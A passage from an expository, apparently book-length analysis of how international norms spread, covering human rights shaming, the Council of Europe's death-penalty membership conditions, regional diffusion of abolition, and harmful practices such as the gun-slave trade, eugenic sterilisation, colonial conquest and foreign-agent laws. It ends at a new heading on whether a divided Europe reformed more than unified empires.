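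Some leaders may find it easier to pass an election law than to control the police. Others may use violence to undo the reform's effect. Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe held elections but beat and tortured opposition supporters during the campaigns. Critics may also speak out when they expect abuses to get worse, which would make shaming look more harmful than it is.

*Shame on You* (Franklin 2008) reports a more encouraging result from 873 protests and other challenges to governments in seven Latin American countries between 1981 and 1995. Governments that had faced human rights criticism repressed later challenges less. Criticism may restrain a government's response to a public demonstration more than it restrains torture in secret prisons.

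The effect also depends on who is criticising. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), the political scientist Rochelle Terman argues that criticism from a rival can strengthen a government at home, because its leaders can describe it as an attack on the nation and win support by defying it. Criticism from a friend is harder to dismiss and puts a useful relationship at risk, but that risk also makes friends reluctant to criticise. In the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states comment on one another's human rights records, governments are more likely to accept a recommendation from a friendly state than the same recommendation from another country. But accepting a recommendation commits a government to very little, so this is weak evidence about what it does afterwards.

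During the Cold War, Soviet propaganda about segregation helped persuade the American federal government to support civil rights, which seems to conflict with Terman's argument. But American officials worried about opinion in Asia and Africa, not about Soviet approval. A rival's criticism may work best when it reaches other countries whose support the accused government needs.

### Norms that stall or retreat

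Critics of the life-cycle model object that scholars built it mainly from successful campaigns for causes that Western liberals support. Even among liberal causes, rights for gay people have divided states instead of spreading to all of them. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledged that many norms never reach a tipping point. Many campaigners against slavery and for women's suffrage also campaigned against alcohol, but that campaign won over too few states.

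Keck and Sikkink argue that norms spread best if they protect innocent people from bodily harm or promise equality before the law. This fits the campaigns against slavery and land mines, but people can easily describe a successful cause in such terms afterwards. Richard Price, who studied the ban on chemical weapons, argued that these weapons were no more terrible than others that states continued to allow.

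The model can also describe how a bad norm spreads. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that racial superiority and imperialism were once powerful norms whose supporters thought them good. The fact that everyone takes a norm for granted is therefore no evidence that it is right, and may make its faults harder to notice.

Later scholars have paid more attention to norms that people still dispute. In *Norm internalisation revisited*, García Iommi (2019) argues that states do not comply almost automatically with a norm they have internalised. People may accept that a norm is valid and still argue about how it applies in a particular case. She adds a fourth stage, regression, in which a norm becomes obsolete, changes or gives way to another. Several European states, for example, have left the land-mine treaty.

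García Iommi tests her account using the ban on torture. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States used brutal methods to interrogate suspected terrorists. Justice Department lawyers argued in 2002 that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. The government did not claim that torture was acceptable. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, the need for the lawyers' argument shows that the norm still existed, but the norm did little to protect the prisoners.

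## Did membership conditions end the death penalty in Europe?

From the mid-1990s, the Council of Europe admitted new members only if their governments promised to stop executions at once and abolish the death penalty within a few years. This was a stronger sanction than governments usually face for torturing prisoners, which may bring years of criticism but rarely leads to expulsion from international organisations. The Council, which now has 46 member states, is separate from the European Union (EU). It drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, which a court in Strasbourg enforces.

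The conditions probably saved many lives in Ukraine and Russia, which were executing dozens of prisoners a year when they joined. The conditions had much less effect elsewhere in Europe, because most countries had stopped executions before they were introduced.

### How abolition became a condition

The 1950 Convention allowed courts to impose death sentences. In 1983 the Council of Europe adopted Protocol No. 6, an optional addition under which states gave up the death penalty in peacetime but could keep it for war. In its preamble (*ETS No. 114*, 1983), governments noted "a general tendency in favour of" abolition in several member states. Protocol No. 13, adopted in 2002, extends the ban to wartime. Its preamble (*ETS No. 187*) calls everyone's right to life "a basic value in a democratic society" and abolition essential to protecting it. In less than twenty years, European governments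 went from noting a trend to treating abolition as part of democracy, much as Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle would predict.

The Council made abolition a condition of membership in the years between the two treaties. Its Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, gives an opinion on each application. In its June 1996 resolution, *Abolition of the death penalty in Europe*, the Assembly reminded applicants that they had to introduce a moratorium on executions when they joined and had to be willing to sign and ratify Protocol No. 6. According to Fawn's *Death Penalty as Democratization* (2016), the usual deadline for full repeal was three years, though Latvia had promised to ratify within one. Daniel Tarschys, who led the Council's staff in the late 1990s, called abolition the "litmus test for belonging to a civilized European family of states".

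The EU set a similar requirement. In 1993 its leaders decided that candidate countries must have stable institutions that guarantee human rights, and the EU came to treat abolition as part of that standard. Its Charter of Fundamental Rights, proclaimed in 2000, forbids death sentences and executions.

This was conditionality, a form of coercion in which membership is the reward. It gives an organisation far more influence over applicants than over existing members. The 1996 resolution named eight members, including Britain, Poland and Turkey, that no longer used the death penalty but still had it in law. The Assembly could only urge these members to repeal it, but required applicants to promise to do so.

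Several communist or formerly communist countries abolished the death penalty before the Assembly required it. East Germany did so in 1987. Romania, Czechoslovakia and Hungary followed in 1990, soon after their dictatorships fell. They may have been trying to impress the Council in advance, much as Denmark banned the slave trade in expectation of a British ban. But they had also recently lived under governments that had executed political opponents, which gave them a strong reason of their own for abolition.

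### Ukraine, Russia, Turkey and Belarus

| Country | Relationship with the Council of Europe | Last known execution | Law in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Joined in 1995 | 1997 | Abolished in 2000 |
| Russia | Joined in 1996, expelled in 2022 | 1996 (1999 in Chechnya) | Retained, with a moratorium |
| Turkey | Member since its early years | 1984 | Abolished for peacetime in 2002, fully in 2004 |
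| Belarus | Never joined | 2022 | Retained and extended |

Ukraine promised to suspend executions from the day it joined the Council of Europe, in November 1995. It then executed 89 people in the first half of 1996, according to official information cited in the Parliamentary Assembly's *Honouring of the commitment entered into by Ukraine* (1997). The authorities apparently did not tell the prisoners' families, and reportedly buried the dead in unmarked graves. Ukrainian officials disclosed the figure at a seminar on abolition that the Council had helped to organise in Kyiv. The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the officials thought there had probably been another 50 to 100 executions since June.

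In January 1997 the Assembly warned that it might refuse to accept Ukraine's parliamentary delegation at its next session if Ukraine carried out any more executions. Ukraine suspended executions that March, but its parliament still would not repeal the death penalty, and the Assembly renewed its threats in 1999. That December, Ukraine's Constitutional Court ruled the penalty unconstitutional, and parliament removed it from the criminal code a few months later. The Council had lost its main incentive by admitting Ukraine before the country kept its promise, but it regained influence by threatening to take away some of the rights of membership.

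Russia joined the Council of Europe in February 1996. It executed 53 people in the first half of that year but none after 2 August, according to the Parliamentary Assembly's *Honouring of the commitment entered into by Russia* (1997). Russia stopped about five weeks after the Assembly's first public warning. Separatist authorities in Chechnya, then outside Moscow's control, continued to execute people until 1999.

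The Russian government signed Protocol No. 6 in 1997, but parliament never ratified it. According to Veldhoen's (2026) report for the Assembly, *Towards the universal abolition of the death penalty in all circumstances*, the Constitutional Court did more to keep the moratorium in place. In 1999 the court barred death sentences until every region had jury trials. In 2009, when that condition was nearly met, the court extended the moratorium indefinitely, citing a trend in international law and Russia's commitments, including those made to join the Council. Russia's unfulfilled promise thus gave its judges a legal reason to prevent executions, even though parliament refused to change the law.

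Turkey had belonged to the Council of Europe for about half a century and had not executed anyone since 1984, but it kept the death penalty until it had a realistic prospect of joining the EU. In June 1999 a Turkish court sentenced Abdullah Öcalan, the leader of the Kurdish insurgency, to death. Six months later the EU accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership. The government then postponed Öcalan's execution while the European Court of Human Rights considered his case. In August 2002, four months before an EU summit that was due to discuss opening negotiations, parliament abolished the death penalty in peacetime. The Nationalist Movement Party, a member of the governing coalition, voted against the change. It is hard to see why parliament would have spared such a widely hated prisoner then if Turkey had not been seeking EU membership.

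Belarus shows what could happen in a neighbouring country that did not join. In 1996 President Alexander Lukashenko held a referendum on abolition, which about 80 per cent of voters opposed, according to the official result. Veldhoen reports that Lukashenko extended the death penalty to attempted terrorism in 2022 and to treason by officials and soldiers in 2023. The last reported execution was in 2022. Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* records no executions or new death sentences in Belarus that year, for the first time since Lukashenko took office in 1994. But Belarus keeps its figures secret, and at least four people were under sentence of death in February 2026.

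Russia and Belarus make the most useful comparison, because both inherited Soviet criminal law and both became authoritarian. Russia joined the Council and stopped executing people within months, while Belarus stayed out and continued executions for at least another 26 years. But membership depended partly on how a country was governed. The 1996 referendum also gave Lukashenko much greater powers, and the Assembly suspended Belarus's guest status soon afterwards. A ruler willing to give up power to join might have ended executions anyway.

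### Pressure or conviction?

If Eastern European governments had come to believe that the death penalty was wrong, they might also have committed themselves to abolition where nobody was pressing them to. Neumayer (2008), in *Death penalty abolition and the ratification of the second optional protocol*, compared why countries abolished the death penalty at home with why they ratified the UN treaty against it, an addition to the UN's main covenant on civil and political rights. For Eastern European countries, membership of the Council of Europe mattered for abolition at home but had no influence on whether they ratified the treaty. Western European governments had pressed them to abolish the death penalty at home but not to ratify the treaty.

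Late ratification of the UN treaty is weak evidence that these governments were insincere, though Neumayer's result suggests that they were responding more to pressure than to conviction. France abolished the death penalty in 1981 and became one of its leading opponents, yet ratified the treaty only in 2007, according to *Second Optional Protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law. Bulgaria and Georgia had ratified it in 1999. France's Constitutional Council had ruled in 2005 that the country would have to amend its constitution before ratifying, because the treaty has no provision for withdrawal. A government that had already ratified Protocol No. 6 could also have thought a second treaty would add little.

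All of the Council's members have since ratified the UN treaty, most recently Armenia in 2021. Some governments may therefore have abolished the death penalty under pressure and accepted abolition later. Neumayer also found that democracy, left-wing government and the example of neighbouring countries sped up ratification. Richer countries ratified sooner, although wealth made no difference to abolition at home.

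### The influence of neighbours

The European conditions came late in a much longer history. In 1863 Venezuela became one of the first countries to abolish the death penalty for all crimes, and eight of the first ten complete abolitions took place in Latin America. A statistical study of every independent country between 1800 and 2021 gives these shares:

| Status of the death penalty | 1900 (%) | 1970 (%) | 2021 (%) |
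|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 73 | 70 | 18 |
| In law, but no execution for ten years | 7 | 13 | 24 |
| Abolished for ordinary crimes only | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Abolished completely | 11 | 9 | 55 |

Abolition began to spread quickly in the mid-1970s, about twenty years before the Council made it a condition of membership. By the end of 2025, Amnesty International counted 113 countries that had completely abolished the death penalty. The Council has 46 members, so 67 of these countries were outside it, and most of those had no prospect of joining.

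The study covers 19,010 country-years (one observation per country per year), with 106 complete abolitions and 273 partial or complete steps towards abolition. The main tests excluded countries once they had abolished the penalty and country-years with missing data, which left 11,452 country-years and 93 complete abolitions. For each country and year, the researchers calculated the share of other countries that had already abolished the penalty, both worldwide and among countries in the same region, countries with the same main religion and former colonies of the same empire. They then tested whether a higher share made abolition more likely the following year, allowing for democracy, income, national power, Islam and the type of legal system.

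Each of the four shares predicted complete abolition when the researchers tested it alone. When they tested all four together, the regional share had the clearest effect. Countries with legal systems based on English common law appeared less likely to abolish the penalty, but this difference disappeared when they allowed for the influence of other former colonies. Many common-law countries had inherited the death penalty from Britain along with their criminal law.

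The separate effects are uncertain because the groups overlap. Honduras and Costa Rica, for example, are in the same region, are both mainly Catholic and were both Spanish colonies, so when Costa Rica abolished the penalty in 1877, the share of abolitionist countries rose in three of Honduras's groups at once. Suppose a country's chance of abolition depends on exp(a × regional share + b × religious share), as in the model of adoption described earlier. If the two shares always rise together, then a = 2 and b = 0 give the same predictions as a = 0 and b = 2, and no amount of data could show which is right.

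A single common factor accounts for more than 70 per cent of the variation in the study's shares, so the estimates rely heavily on countries whose groups differ. The Philippines, for example, has a religion in common with Latin America but is in a different region, and it abolished the death penalty in 2006, days before its president met the pope. When the researchers divided the data at 1980 and counted smaller steps as well as complete abolition, no single group had a detectable effect, but an index that combined all four groups predicted abolition in both periods.

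Even a reliable regional effect would not show why neighbours matter. An Eastern European government in the 1990s could have copied its western neighbours because it admired them or because they would not otherwise let it join their organisations. The study does not measure membership conditions separately, so both motives would appear as regional influence.

Powerful states were less likely to abolish the death penalty. The researchers measured power by an index of military spending, soldiers, energy use, iron and steel production, and urban and total population. After 1980, powerful states were no longer detectably less likely to abolish the penalty completely, but they were still less likely to take smaller steps. The United States, China, India and Japan all still have it. Outside pressure tends to be weakest on states strong enough to ignore it, as with Britain and the slave trade.

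Governments probably learned little from one another about whether executions prevent murder. In 2012 the National Research Council, which advises the American government, concluded that existing studies could not show whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. Still, the countries that abolished the penalty saw no obvious crime wave, which could reassure a cautious government and made the penalty harder to defend as indispensable.

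### More abolition and more executions

Amnesty International recorded at least 2,707 executions in 2025, 78 per cent more than in 2024 and the most since 1981. The total leaves out Vietnam, North Korea and China, where Amnesty believes the government executes thousands of people a year. Iran carried out at least 2,159 executions, about 80 per cent of the recorded total. The Death Penalty Information Center, an American research organisation, puts the increase in Iran at 122 per cent. Recorded executions outside Iran hardly changed, from about 546 to 548.

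Only 17 countries are known to have executed anyone in 2025, so the norm against the death penalty had not collapsed. But a norm that most countries accept can still leave many people unprotected. Drug offenders made up 46 per cent of the people Iran executed, and its government had little to gain from European approval.

In August 2026 Lebanon's parliament voted to abolish the death penalty, with only Hezbollah's bloc opposed. Lebanon had observed an unofficial moratorium since 2004, according to ABC News' *Lebanon abolishes death penalty in landmark parliament vote* (2026). According to Naharnet's *EU hails Lebanon’s death penalty abolition as 'significant step forward'* (2026), the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it an example for other countries in the Middle East. Lebanon is not a candidate for the EU, so no membership condition can explain the vote, though its government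 depends on European support.

Israel moved in the opposite direction. It had abolished the death penalty for murder in 1954 and last executed someone in 1962, but in March 2026 its parliament passed a law introducing the penalty for Palestinians convicted of deadly attacks. In May the military order for the occupied West Bank made death mandatory in such cases unless a court finds special reasons for life imprisonment. On 29 November the army announced the first case, against a man it accuses of killing an Israeli in September, according to The Straits Times' *Israel to seek death penalty for Palestinian, in first case* (2026). Defence Minister Israel Katz said death should be the rule for attackers who killed "in cold blood". Rights groups call the law discriminatory because it would apply mainly to Palestinians.

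Israel has been an observer at the Council's Assembly since 1957 and had voted for UN resolutions in favour of a moratorium on executions. Veldhoen's report urged Israel not to pass the law. In February 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked for a milder bill because he feared the reaction abroad. The law as passed lets military judges choose life imprisonment, which an earlier version did not. Foreign opinion may therefore have softened the law, but it did not stop it, and Israel had much less to lose as an observer than a member would have.

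### Does abolition last when membership matters less?

Governments often abolished the death penalty against the wishes of their voters. When France did so in 1981, about six in ten people wanted to keep it. Opinion can change afterwards, though slowly. In Britain, which stopped hanging murderers in the 1960s, the British Social Attitudes survey found that public support for the death penalty fell from about three-quarters in 1986 to 48 per cent in 2014. A government that abolishes the death penalty to satisfy other countries may therefore have to resist its own public for decades.

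Membership helps keep the death penalty abolished. In 2015, after the murder of a shop assistant, the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, suggested keeping the death penalty on the agenda. EU leaders warned that a member could not bring it back, and he soon said that his government had no plan to. Veldhoen's draft resolution likewise describes reintroduction as incompatible with membership of the Council of Europe.

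Turkey and Russia are harder tests, because membership lost much of its attraction for both. After a failed coup in 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said that he would approve the death penalty if parliament voted to restore it. The EU replied that restoring it would end Turkey's membership talks. The talks later stalled, but parliament has still not restored the penalty. If it did, Turkey would be in breach of Protocols No. 6 and No. 13 and could lose its place in the Council of Europe.

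The Council of Europe suspended Russia in February 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine and expelled it the next month, so Russia no longer has a membership to lose by resuming executions. After the suspension, the former president Dmitry Medvedev called it a good opportunity to restore the death penalty. Later that year, a court run by Russian-backed separatists in Donetsk sentenced two Britons and a Moroccan to death for fighting for Ukraine, though they were freed in a prisoner exchange. Yet Amnesty International reported that Russia was still observing its moratorium in 2025. The Constitutional Court's ruling, which the Council's membership conditions helped to produce, remains in force. But the ruling is only as secure as the court's independence, and Russia's government could probably overcome it if it wanted to.

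A treaty can also stop a country outside the Council of Europe from restoring the death penalty. In 2025 President Sadyr Japarov of Kyrgyzstan proposed bringing it back after the rape and murder of a 17-year-old girl. Kyrgyzstan is not a Council member, but it had banned the penalty in its constitution and ratified the UN treaty in 2010. In December its Constitutional Court cited both the ban and the treaty when it ruled that the government could not put the proposal to a referendum. Western Europe had neglected to press the UN treaty on its neighbours, but the treaty proved useful because a state cannot legally withdraw from it.

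Abolition has often failed to last without such commitments. Honduras has abolished the death penalty three times, and Argentina, Peru, the Philippines and Switzerland twice each. Europe's treaties and membership rules make a reversal much less likely. They would also make a mistaken reform harder to reverse, since a European government that wanted to try another policy would have to break its treaties or leave the organization that required the reform.

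## Do harmful practices spread the same way?

Slave-raiding, forced sterilisation and colonial conquest spread from state to state through the same four mechanisms as moral reforms. Historians have documented a serious harm that spread through each mechanism, though they disagree about how much foreign influence contributed to some of these harms.

### Guns for captives

In eighteenth-century West Africa, a kingdom without muskets was in danger from neighbours who had them. European traders sold muskets and gunpowder on the coast, and mostly wanted captives in return. In 1974 Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn called this a prisoners' dilemma, in which each side has reason to do something that leaves both worse off. If two neighbouring kingdoms refuse to sell captives, neither has muskets and both are fairly safe. If one begins to sell, it can raid the other, which then needs muskets too and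 has little but captives to pay with. Both end up armed but no safer, and both have lost people to the trade.

In *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, Whatley (2017) tested this idea with yearly figures for British gunpowder exports to Africa and British purchases of captives from 1699 to 1807. He used gunpowder because customs records did not list guns separately. The two series rose together, with a correlation of 0.80, but this might mean only that traders paid for captives partly in powder. He therefore estimated the usual long-run relationship between powder, captives and other trade goods, and examined what happened after years of unusually large powder shipments. Raiders needed time to capture people and march them to the coast, so if powder helped them, sales of captives should have risen the following year.

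In Whatley's preferred model, powder shipments 10 per cent above their usual level led to about 1.5 per cent more purchases of captives the next year. Larger purchases were in turn followed by larger powder shipments for two or three years. Whatley also estimated the effect of powder on purchases using the ends of European wars, when British mills had spare capacity and could make powder for Africa cheaply. This estimate was slightly larger, though peace also made it easier to ship captives.

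The evidence is weaker than Whatley's summary suggests. The main estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.053), and comes that close only when he gives more weight to years in which Britain dominated the ports where it traded. He repeated the test with 17 other categories of goods. Wrought iron, which may have included firearms, gave a similar result, but glass, some textiles and miscellaneous manufactures also had significant effects. Whatley writes that 1 per cent more gunpowder increased slave exports by an average of 50 per cent over five years, but his regressions imply an increase of about half of 1 per cent.

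Several historians think the gun-slave hypothesis is too simple. John Thornton argues that African rulers bought guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. Philip Curtin described many captives as a by-product of political wars. Whatley replies that the trade also changed why rulers fought. The Asante confederation, for example, formed partly for protection against Denkyira, a state that sold captives for guns. Asante obtained guns, defeated Denkyira in 1701, and went on to conquer most of what is now Ghana and stop weapons from reaching its northern territories. Guns and slaving probably reinforced each other in places like this, though the size of the effect is uncertain. A ruler there who refused to sell captives might leave his own people easier to enslave, whereas Kant expected competition to make rulers free their subjects.

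### Sterilisation laws

Governments copied compulsory sterilisation from states they considered scientifically advanced. Amy and Rowlands's *Legalised non-consensual sterilisation* reports that Indiana passed the first such law in 1907 and that 17 American states had one within ten years. Supporters of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity through selective breeding, believed that children inherited mental illness, low intelligence and criminality from their parents. In 1927 the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one. Alberta passed a sterilisation law in 1928, followed by Denmark in 1929, Germany in 1933, Norway and Sweden in 1934, and Finland in 1935. American states sterilised more than 65,000 people, and doctors in Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000.

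Eugenics Archive's *International Eugenics* describes the eugenics laws in Alberta, Sweden, Norway and Germany as based largely on American precedents. The American eugenicist Harry Laughlin published a model law in 1922, and German officials drew on it. But ideas travelled in several directions. According to *Race biology*, an international eugenics committee in London used a Norwegian programme of 1908 as a model. Nordic governments also hoped to cut welfare costs during an economic crisis, as nordics.info's *Eugenics in the Nordic countries* explains. Even within the United States, it is unclear why the laws spread so quickly. *The Limits of Morality* (Toner et al., 2019) found that many scholars had proposed explanations but none had set out to identify the reasons.

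Governments could not have learned from the results of eugenic laws, because the laws were supposed to improve future generations. They could see only that respected scientists and states approved. In 1934 the *New England Journal of Medicine* called Germany "perhaps the most progressive nation" in restricting births among the "unfit."

Governments already had a genetic reason to doubt that the policy would work. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a condition caused by a recessive gene, which has an effect only in people who inherit it from both parents. The gene's frequency, q, is then 0.01, and there are 198 healthy carriers for every person with the condition. If a government sterilises everyone with the condition before they have children, the frequency after n generations is q / (1 + nq). Halving it would take 100 generations, or about 2,500 years. The British geneticist Reginald Punnett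 published a similar calculation in 1917, yet the laws continued to spread.

Domestic opposition stopped sterilisation laws in some places. Catholic provinces in Canada did not adopt them. In Britain, where the eugenics movement began, the Labour Party thought the proposed laws were aimed at the working class, and Parliament never passed one. Differences among states therefore protected some people from a popular mistake, as Hume would have expected.

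### German lawyers and American race law

The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took full citizenship from German Jews and banned them from marrying or having sex with people "of German blood". In *Hitler's American Model* (2017), the legal scholar James Whitman argues that American laws on citizenship and marriage influenced the drafters. He draws on a stenographer's record of a June 1934 meeting where leading Nazi lawyers discussed race legislation. According to the publisher's summary, the Nazis sometimes rejected American practices as too harsh. Some American states, for example, classified anyone with a single black ancestor as black.

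In *The Outcome of Influence*, a review of the book, Dudziak (2019) accepts that the German lawyers used American law as an example but stresses that they did not copy its text. Thirty American states banned marriage between white and black people, and many also imposed criminal penalties on the couples, which was rare elsewhere. Maryland's penalty was eighteen months to ten years in prison. The German drafters discussed these penalties in detail.

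Tikvah's *Did American Racism Inspire the Nazis?* (2017) rejects Whitman's conclusion and accuses him of trying to discredit American institutions by associating them with Hitler. Earlier scholars had played down American influence because Nazi lawyers thought that Southern-style segregation would not work in Germany. Möschel (2019), in *James Whitman's, Hitler's American Model*, finds the evidence on marriage and citizenship convincing, and notes that comparative lawyers had long assumed that only liberal constitutional ideas spread between countries.

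The record shows what the lawyers studied, but not what they would have done without American examples. The Nazi party had already demanded in 1920 that only people of German blood should be citizens, and German officials had banned mixed marriages in South West Africa in 1905, so American law more plausibly influenced the methods than the aim. It also let the drafters present racial legislation as normal.

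Foreign opinion restrained the German drafters slightly. One regretted that foreign policy had prevented Germany from criminalising all sex between races, because many countries objected to measures against "coloured races". German Jews, however, had no state of their own to object on their behalf.

### Colonies as a mark of rank

A state may also copy a harmful practice to prove that it belongs among the great powers. Between 1881 and 1912, European states conquered almost all of Africa. *Status Competition and Territorial Aggression* (Barnhart 2014) argues that wounded national pride started this rush. France, which had lost a war to Prussia in 1871, seized Tunisia in 1881 to show that it was still a great power. Germany reversed its policy and claimed colonies in 1884 after its leaders felt that Britain had disrespected them. Both governments expected colonies to be expensive and hard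 to defend. Their expansion then threatened the standing and security of Italy and Britain, which responded by seizing territory of their own.

Other historians emphasise markets, investment or the defence of trade routes. Barnhart replies that these factors do not explain when each state acted, and that leaders often gave economic reasons only after a conquest. She does not claim that status explains every conquest.

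Japan's leaders openly copied European empire-building. In 1887 the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, wrote that Japan had to create a European-style empire on the edge of Asia. Japan took Taiwan in 1895 and annexed Korea in 1910. It had abolished flogging at home as part of the legal reforms that helped it win equal treaties. But in 1904 its government in Taiwan introduced flogging for Taiwanese and Chinese offenders, though not for Japanese ones. European governments had little reason to object, because they flogged people in their own colonies.

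### Penal codes that outlived the empire

Colonial governments spread some harmful laws by coercion. In 1860 British officials in India enacted a penal code whose Section 377 punished "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to life imprisonment. Officials used the code as a model in other colonies in Asia and Africa. France had removed sodomy from its criminal law in 1791, so many French colonies did not inherit such a ban.

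In 2014 the political scientists Enze Han and Joseph O'Mahoney compared countries with different colonial histories and found that former British colonies were much more likely than other countries to criminalise homosexual conduct. But they did not find that former British colonies with such laws were slower to repeal them than other former colonies. British rule therefore better explains why many countries began with these laws than why some still keep them. Two former French colonies have also criminalised homosexuality, Mali in 2024 and Burkina Faso in 2025.

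England and Wales partly decriminalised sex between men in 1967, but by then Britain had lost the power to change the law in most of its former colonies. India's Supreme Court did not end the ban on consensual gay sex until 2018. Ugandan politicians came to defend the ban in their country as African tradition, and in 2023 parliament introduced the death penalty for some offences. In response, the World Bank stopped approving new loans to Uganda. It announced in 2025 that it would resume them, although the law was still in force.

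### "Foreign agents" and "propaganda"

Since 2012, several governments have adopted laws that resemble Russia's restrictions on foreign-funded organisations. Russia's law required groups that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity to register as "foreign agents", a phrase that suggests spying to many Russians. Kyrgyzstan passed a law in 2024 that repeats much of the Russian wording. Georgia passed a similar law that year, despite mass protests and warnings from the EU, which Georgia hoped to join.

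Supporters of foreign-agent laws argue that citizens should know when foreigners pay for political campaigns, and point out that the United States has had a Foreign Agents Registration Act since 1938. In 2025 Georgia's parliament passed a second such law, which the government described as a translation of the American one. The American law mainly covers people who act at a foreign client's direction or request, whereas the Russian law at first required only foreign funding and political activity. The prosecution of W. E. B. Du Bois showed that governments can abuse the American law too.

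These laws also have domestic causes. Kendra Dupuy, James Ron and Aseem Prakash found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries restricted foreign funding for NGOs between 1993 and 2012, mostly before they could have copied Russia's 2012 law. In countries that received a lot of foreign aid, governments were more likely to impose these restrictions after competitive elections. Leaders who narrowly survive an election may want to weaken groups that could help their opponents next time.

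Russia also banned "propaganda of non-traditional sexual relations" to children in 2013. Hungary passed a similar law in 2021, Kyrgyzstan in 2023, and Georgia and Bulgaria in 2024. Their governments said the laws protected children and parents' rights. Such laws did not begin in Russia, since Britain had restricted what local councils could publish and teach about homosexuality from 1988 until the early 2000s. Hungary and Bulgaria were already EU members when they passed their laws, so the EU could no longer respond by delaying their entry.

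### Leaving the land-mine treaty

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Russia had never joined the treaty and had laid huge numbers of mines in Ukraine.

The five governments argued that the treaty bound them but not the country most likely to attack them. Finland's border with Russia is more than 1,300 kilometres long, and the Baltic states are so small that an invader could overrun much of their territory before help arrived. Mines can slow an attack and let a small army hold a long front. The treaty still allows mines designed to stop vehicles, but soldiers on foot can clear these more easily if no other mines protect them. The governments also promised to limit the danger to civilians. Unlike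 the militias whose mines prompted many people to support the treaty, a state can record the minefields on its own territory.

Critics reply that mines remain dangerous long after a war and that civilians account for most recorded casualties. They also fear that governments elsewhere will leave the treaty for weaker reasons. Norway, which borders Russia and belongs to NATO, decided to stay. Governments facing the same threat therefore did not all make the same choice, though Norway's border is much shorter and lies in the Arctic.

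The withdrawals are a case of competition, because a rival's weapons made it riskier for each state to keep its promise. They are weaker evidence that the five governments influenced one another, since all five were reacting to the invasion of Ukraine. However, the Baltic states and Poland announced their recommendation together, which made it harder to single one of them out for criticism. If mines deter an invasion, leaving the treaty could prevent more deaths than it causes, but states would face the same pressure to leave even if it did not.

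### What decides the direction

Four conditions help explain why states sometimes copy harmful practices and sometimes copy reforms.

| Practice | What leaders hoped to gain | Who bore most of the cost | Was the harm visible abroad? | Whose approval mattered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling captives for guns | Weapons and wealth | Captives and weaker neighbours | Little, before abolitionists publicised it | European buyers |
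| Forced sterilisation | Lower welfare costs | Disabled and poor people | Little | Scientists and admired states |
| Colonial conquest | Rank, land and trade | Conquered peoples | Yes, but many saw it as an achievement | Other great powers |
| "Foreign agent" laws | Weaker critics | Campaigners and journalists | Yes | Domestic supporters and friendly governments |
| Leaving the mine treaty | Stronger defence | Soldiers and civilians near any future minefields | Yes | Voters and NATO allies |

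Competition favours whatever strengthens a state, so it spreads a harmful practice when the state gains and the harm falls on others. The people harmed by these practices were mostly foreigners, colonial subjects or people with little political power, and their suffering did not weaken the governments responsible. A state that mistreats people who can vote, emigrate or refuse to fight is more likely to suffer some of the harm itself.

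Visibility helps stop a harmful practice only if the people who see it disapprove. Europeans could read about colonial wars in newspapers, and many admired the wars. Sterilisation was less visible because it took place in closed institutions, and some victims did not know what doctors had done to them.

Seeking approval can therefore lead leaders to copy harmful practices as well as reforms. Japan's leaders wanted Western governments to treat them as equals, and this contributed both to the end of judicial torture in Japan and to the conquest of Korea. A government can also adopt a reform to embarrass a rival. Saint (2020) found in *Empowering Resistance?* that Cuba endorsed international norms on torture, chemical weapons and biodiversity partly to shame or restrain the United States, though critics have accused Cuba's own government of abusing prisoners.

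### Did competition also end these practices?

Defenders of rivalry can answer that competition eventually discredits harmful practices too. Eugenics is their best example, since Germany took it furthest, lost the Second World War and made the idea disreputable.

But according to Amy and Rowlands, only Germany and Austria suspended their sterilisation laws straight after the war, and they did so under Allied occupation. In the other ten countries where forced sterilisation was legal and in use, nothing changed in the first post-war years. Denmark kept its law until 1967, Alberta until 1972, and Sweden until 1976. North Carolina expanded its programme in the 1950s and 1960s. *Eugenics and Involuntary Sterilization* (2015) reports that from the late 1930s advocates also defended the practice on new grounds, as a way to protect vulnerable women from unwanted pregnancies.

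Defeat in war does not make a state abandon a practice that the victors also tolerate. In Japan, doctors had sterilised 454 people under a 1940 law by 1945. A harsher law, passed in 1948 during the American occupation, led to about 16,500 compulsory sterilisations, and parliament removed its eugenic provisions only in 1996.

Comparison with other countries could even protect forced sterilisation. In 1957 the West German government said the 1933 sterilisation law was not typically Nazi, because Sweden, Denmark, Finland and some American states had similar laws. Victims struggled for decades to get compensation. Outside Germany and Austria, better knowledge of genetics, court cases and campaigns for the rights of patients, women and minorities probably did more to end the practice than the outcome of the war.

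The war still mattered, because a victorious Germany would have kept the largest sterilisation programme in the world and might have won eugenics more admirers. But Soviet, American and British forces defeated Germany because they had more soldiers, factories and oil, not because they had better laws on sterilisation or race. The Allies repealed the Nuremberg Laws in September 1945, while some American states kept their own bans on interracial marriage until the Supreme Court struck them down in 1967.

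## Did divided Europe reform more than unified empires?

Rival states have spread harmful practices as well as reforms, so the value of having many states depends partly on how well moral reform proceeds without them. The closest historical evidence comes from large empires that had no equal neighbour, above all imperial China, which historians and economists have often compared with Europe after the fall of Rome. They give good reasons to think that division helped European dissidents and scientists, but few have tested whether it also made laws more humane.

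### Why Europe stayed divided

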